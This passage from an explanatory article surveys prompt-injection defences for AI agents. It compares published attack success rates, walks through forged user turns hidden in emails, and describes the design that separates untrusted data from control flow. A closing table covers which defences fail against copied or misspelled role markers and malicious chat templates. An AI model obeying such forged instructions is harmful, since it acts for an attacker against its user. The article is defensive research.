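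Rates from different companies are not comparable. In OpenAI's indirect tests, the Luna version of GPT-5.6 was the most resistant, at 2.94 percent, followed by Terra at 3.32 percent and Sol at 3.77 percent. The order was reversed in a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, reported in Anthropic's card. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against Sol, 30.4 percent against Terra and 43.9 percent against Luna. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, at 2.0 percent.

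These published rates don't separate forged turns from other injections, so they don't contradict the finding that Opus 5 obeyed a forged user about as often as the real one in AgentDojo. Edelman and colleagues measured success relative to the real user's requests, many of which the model also failed to carry out. The Gray Swan benchmark counts irreversible harm, such as the theft of private data, which a model may refuse to cause no matter who seems to be asking. A forged request for an ordinary action, such as adding a calendar entry, could be harder to stop, since a classifier that looks for dangerous tool calls is unlikely to block it.

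### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

All of these defences try to make the model recognize or resist an injection. The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes fail and limit the damage a failure can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". It proposes external policy engines to decide which content may authorize an action.

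*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al.) describes the best-known design of this kind, which separates untrusted data from control flow. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. A second model, which can't call tools, reads the emails or web pages and extracts the information the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the plan and checks where each piece of data came from before using it in a sensitive action.

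Suppose the user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one email contains a forged user turn that requests a lunch appointment. The model that reads the email may treat the forged turn as the user's words and produce a strange summary. The appointment still isn't added to the calendar, because the plan has no step that writes to it. This protection doesn't depend on the tokenizer, the marker's vector or whether the model correctly identifies who is speaking.

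The attacker can still influence values within the plan. If the user asks the assistant to pay the amount stated in an invoice, a false invoice can change the amount, and only a rule about payments would catch it. The design also restricts what an agent can do. A request such as "do whatever my manager asks in this email" lets untrusted text determine the actions, so the system has to refuse it, ask for confirmation or give up the protection. The separation does not help if the planning model runs with a malicious chat template, because the attacker's instruction is then in the model's prompt when it writes the plan.

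### Defenses by kind of attack

Most research has focused on attacks that change who seems to be speaking. The table compares the defences across all four kinds of attack. "Untested" means the studies behind these defences report no result for that combination, and "no effect" means the defence acts elsewhere and so can't influence the attack.

| Defense | Who seems to be speaking | Whether and how long the model reasons or writes | What the model retains | The software that runs the model |
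|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer option | Weakens copied role markers on most models tested; misses many tool markers | Misses many reasoning markers; effect on attacks untested | Untested | Should stop typed placeholders with the "special" flag; untested |
| Separate encoding of untrusted text | Keeps out all reserved ids, but copied markers can still work as plain text; substitute markers restore most of the attack | Untested | Untested | Should stop typed placeholders; untested |
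| Deleting markers | Partial; misspelled markers get through | Unreliable against forged reasoning | Untested | Untested |
| Instruction hierarchy | Weak against forged turns | Untested | Untested | No effect |
| StruQ, SecAlign, Meta SecAlign | Untested with identical text and different ids | Untested | Untested | No effect |
| Segment embeddings | Partial | Untested | Untested | No effect |
| ASIDE | Near-complete in one fixed test, at a cost of 11 points of accuracy | Untested | Untested | No effect |
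| Multi-stream models | Untested | Untested | Untested | No effect |
| Role probes | Catch over 99 percent; optimized evasion untested | Untested | Untested | No effect |
| CLASP | Untested | Untested | Strong on known triggers, weaker on new ones | No effect |
| Anthropic's probes and auto mode | Low injection rates overall; no separate figure for forged turns | Untested | Untested | No effect |
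| Separating data from control flow | Blocks unplanned actions by design; false values remain possible | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Checks in the server | No effect | Token limits cap the cost but can cut off answers | No effect | Stop the known placeholder crash |
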